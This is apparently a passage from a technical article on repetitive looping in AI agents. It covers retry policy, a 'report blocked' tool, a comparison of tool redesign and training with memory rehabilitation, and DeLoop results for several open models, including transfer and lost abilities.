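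The retry limit should depend on the error. If a tool fails randomly and independently on 10% of calls, three attempts will all fail only once in 1,000 cases, so an agent limited to three attempts will rarely give up too early. If a password is wrong, even one retry is useless. Each error message should therefore show whether a retry could help.

The agent also needs an accepted way to give up. If the only way to stop is to submit an answer, an agent that has no answer must make one up or keep going. A "report blocked" tool could let the agent record why it is stuck, what it has done so far and what it would need to continue. The agent that wrote "I am giving up" on two identical turns might have used such a tool. The tool can also make an agent give up too easily, so the engineer should test it on tasks the agent can solve as well as on impossible ones.

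### Restoration and compensation

There is a similar distinction in rehabilitation between changing the person and changing the surroundings. Restoration retrains a damaged function, for example with memory exercises. Compensation uses aids such as notebooks, alarms and labelled doors to reduce the problems the damage causes in daily life, and does not depend on the function recovering.

Gopi and colleagues found little evidence that repetitive drills restore memory. Compensating for memory loss works better in practice but often takes long training. One 19-year-old took six months to learn to use a memory notebook independently. He still had severe memory problems afterward, but needed very little help with everyday tasks. In another study, sensors in the home detected whether a person had already completed an activity and gave reminders when needed. Four of the five participants found them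 helpful.

Redesigning an agent's tools closely resembles compensation. The duplicate blocker is like the home sensors because it checks what has already happened without changing the underlying tendency. Unlike a notebook, which a patient must remember to use, the blocker runs automatically.

Training matches clinical restoration less well, because DeLoop gives Qwen3-8B an ability it never had. The clinical preference for compensation also doesn't directly apply, because training reduced loops far more than drills improve patients' memory.

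Redesign is still worth trying first because it is usually cheaper and easy to reverse, and it stays in place when the engineer changes models. Training makes sense when the agent keeps looping even though its record is complete and its tools are clear.

### Checking whether a repair worked

A repair can reduce loops, lower costs, help the agent complete more tasks, or carry over to new kinds of work. Engineers should measure these separately because one can improve without the others. The table below shows DeLoop's results in CodeGym before and after training, with compression on.

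| Model | Loop rate | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

The repair saved money with Qwen3-8B, but the model solved hardly any more tasks. With 300 tasks, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. The gains of about 7 points in the two larger models are more convincing because they are similar, and they recovered most of the success these models had lost through compression.

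Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, so a lower loop rate could just mean that the agent stops sooner. Chen and colleagues therefore compared runs of similar length. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%, a real improvement but much smaller than the headline figure. They also looked at the 164 tasks that the trained Qwen3-8B answered within four steps on average. It solved only 30.1% of them, but the untrained model solved exactly as many and took 13 steps, so answering sooner did not lower accuracy.

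Task success can rise even when loops remain. Qwen3-8B, trained only on pairs from other environments, still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs but solved 31.3% of the tasks.

The hardest test of training is whether its gains transfer to other tasks. In Gopi and colleagues' review, stroke survivors who used a commercial brain-training program improved only on tests that resembled its games. DeLoop-Mix, a version of DeLoop with extra pairs from other environments, gave uneven results with Qwen3-8B. Each environment has its own rule for counting loops.

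| Environment | Similar tasks in training? | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | yes | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | yes | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | no | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | no | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

Looping decreased in every environment, but success rates also fell slightly in the two unfamiliar ones. The untrained model succeeded so rarely there that these small drops may mean nothing. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, transferred better. Training only on CodeGym raised its success rate in ALFWorld from 33.6% to 42.5%, although it still looped in 54.5% of runs.

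The engineer also has to check for lost abilities. After DeLoop, Qwen3-8B scored almost the same on general tests of coding and following instructions, but it lost some useful repetition. Repeated calls that returned new information fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%, and the model retried 36.1% of the time when a retry was reasonable, down from 51.7%. This could hurt an agent that has to wait for slow jobs, even if its loop rate is very low, so the test set should include tasks that the agent can complete only by checking again.
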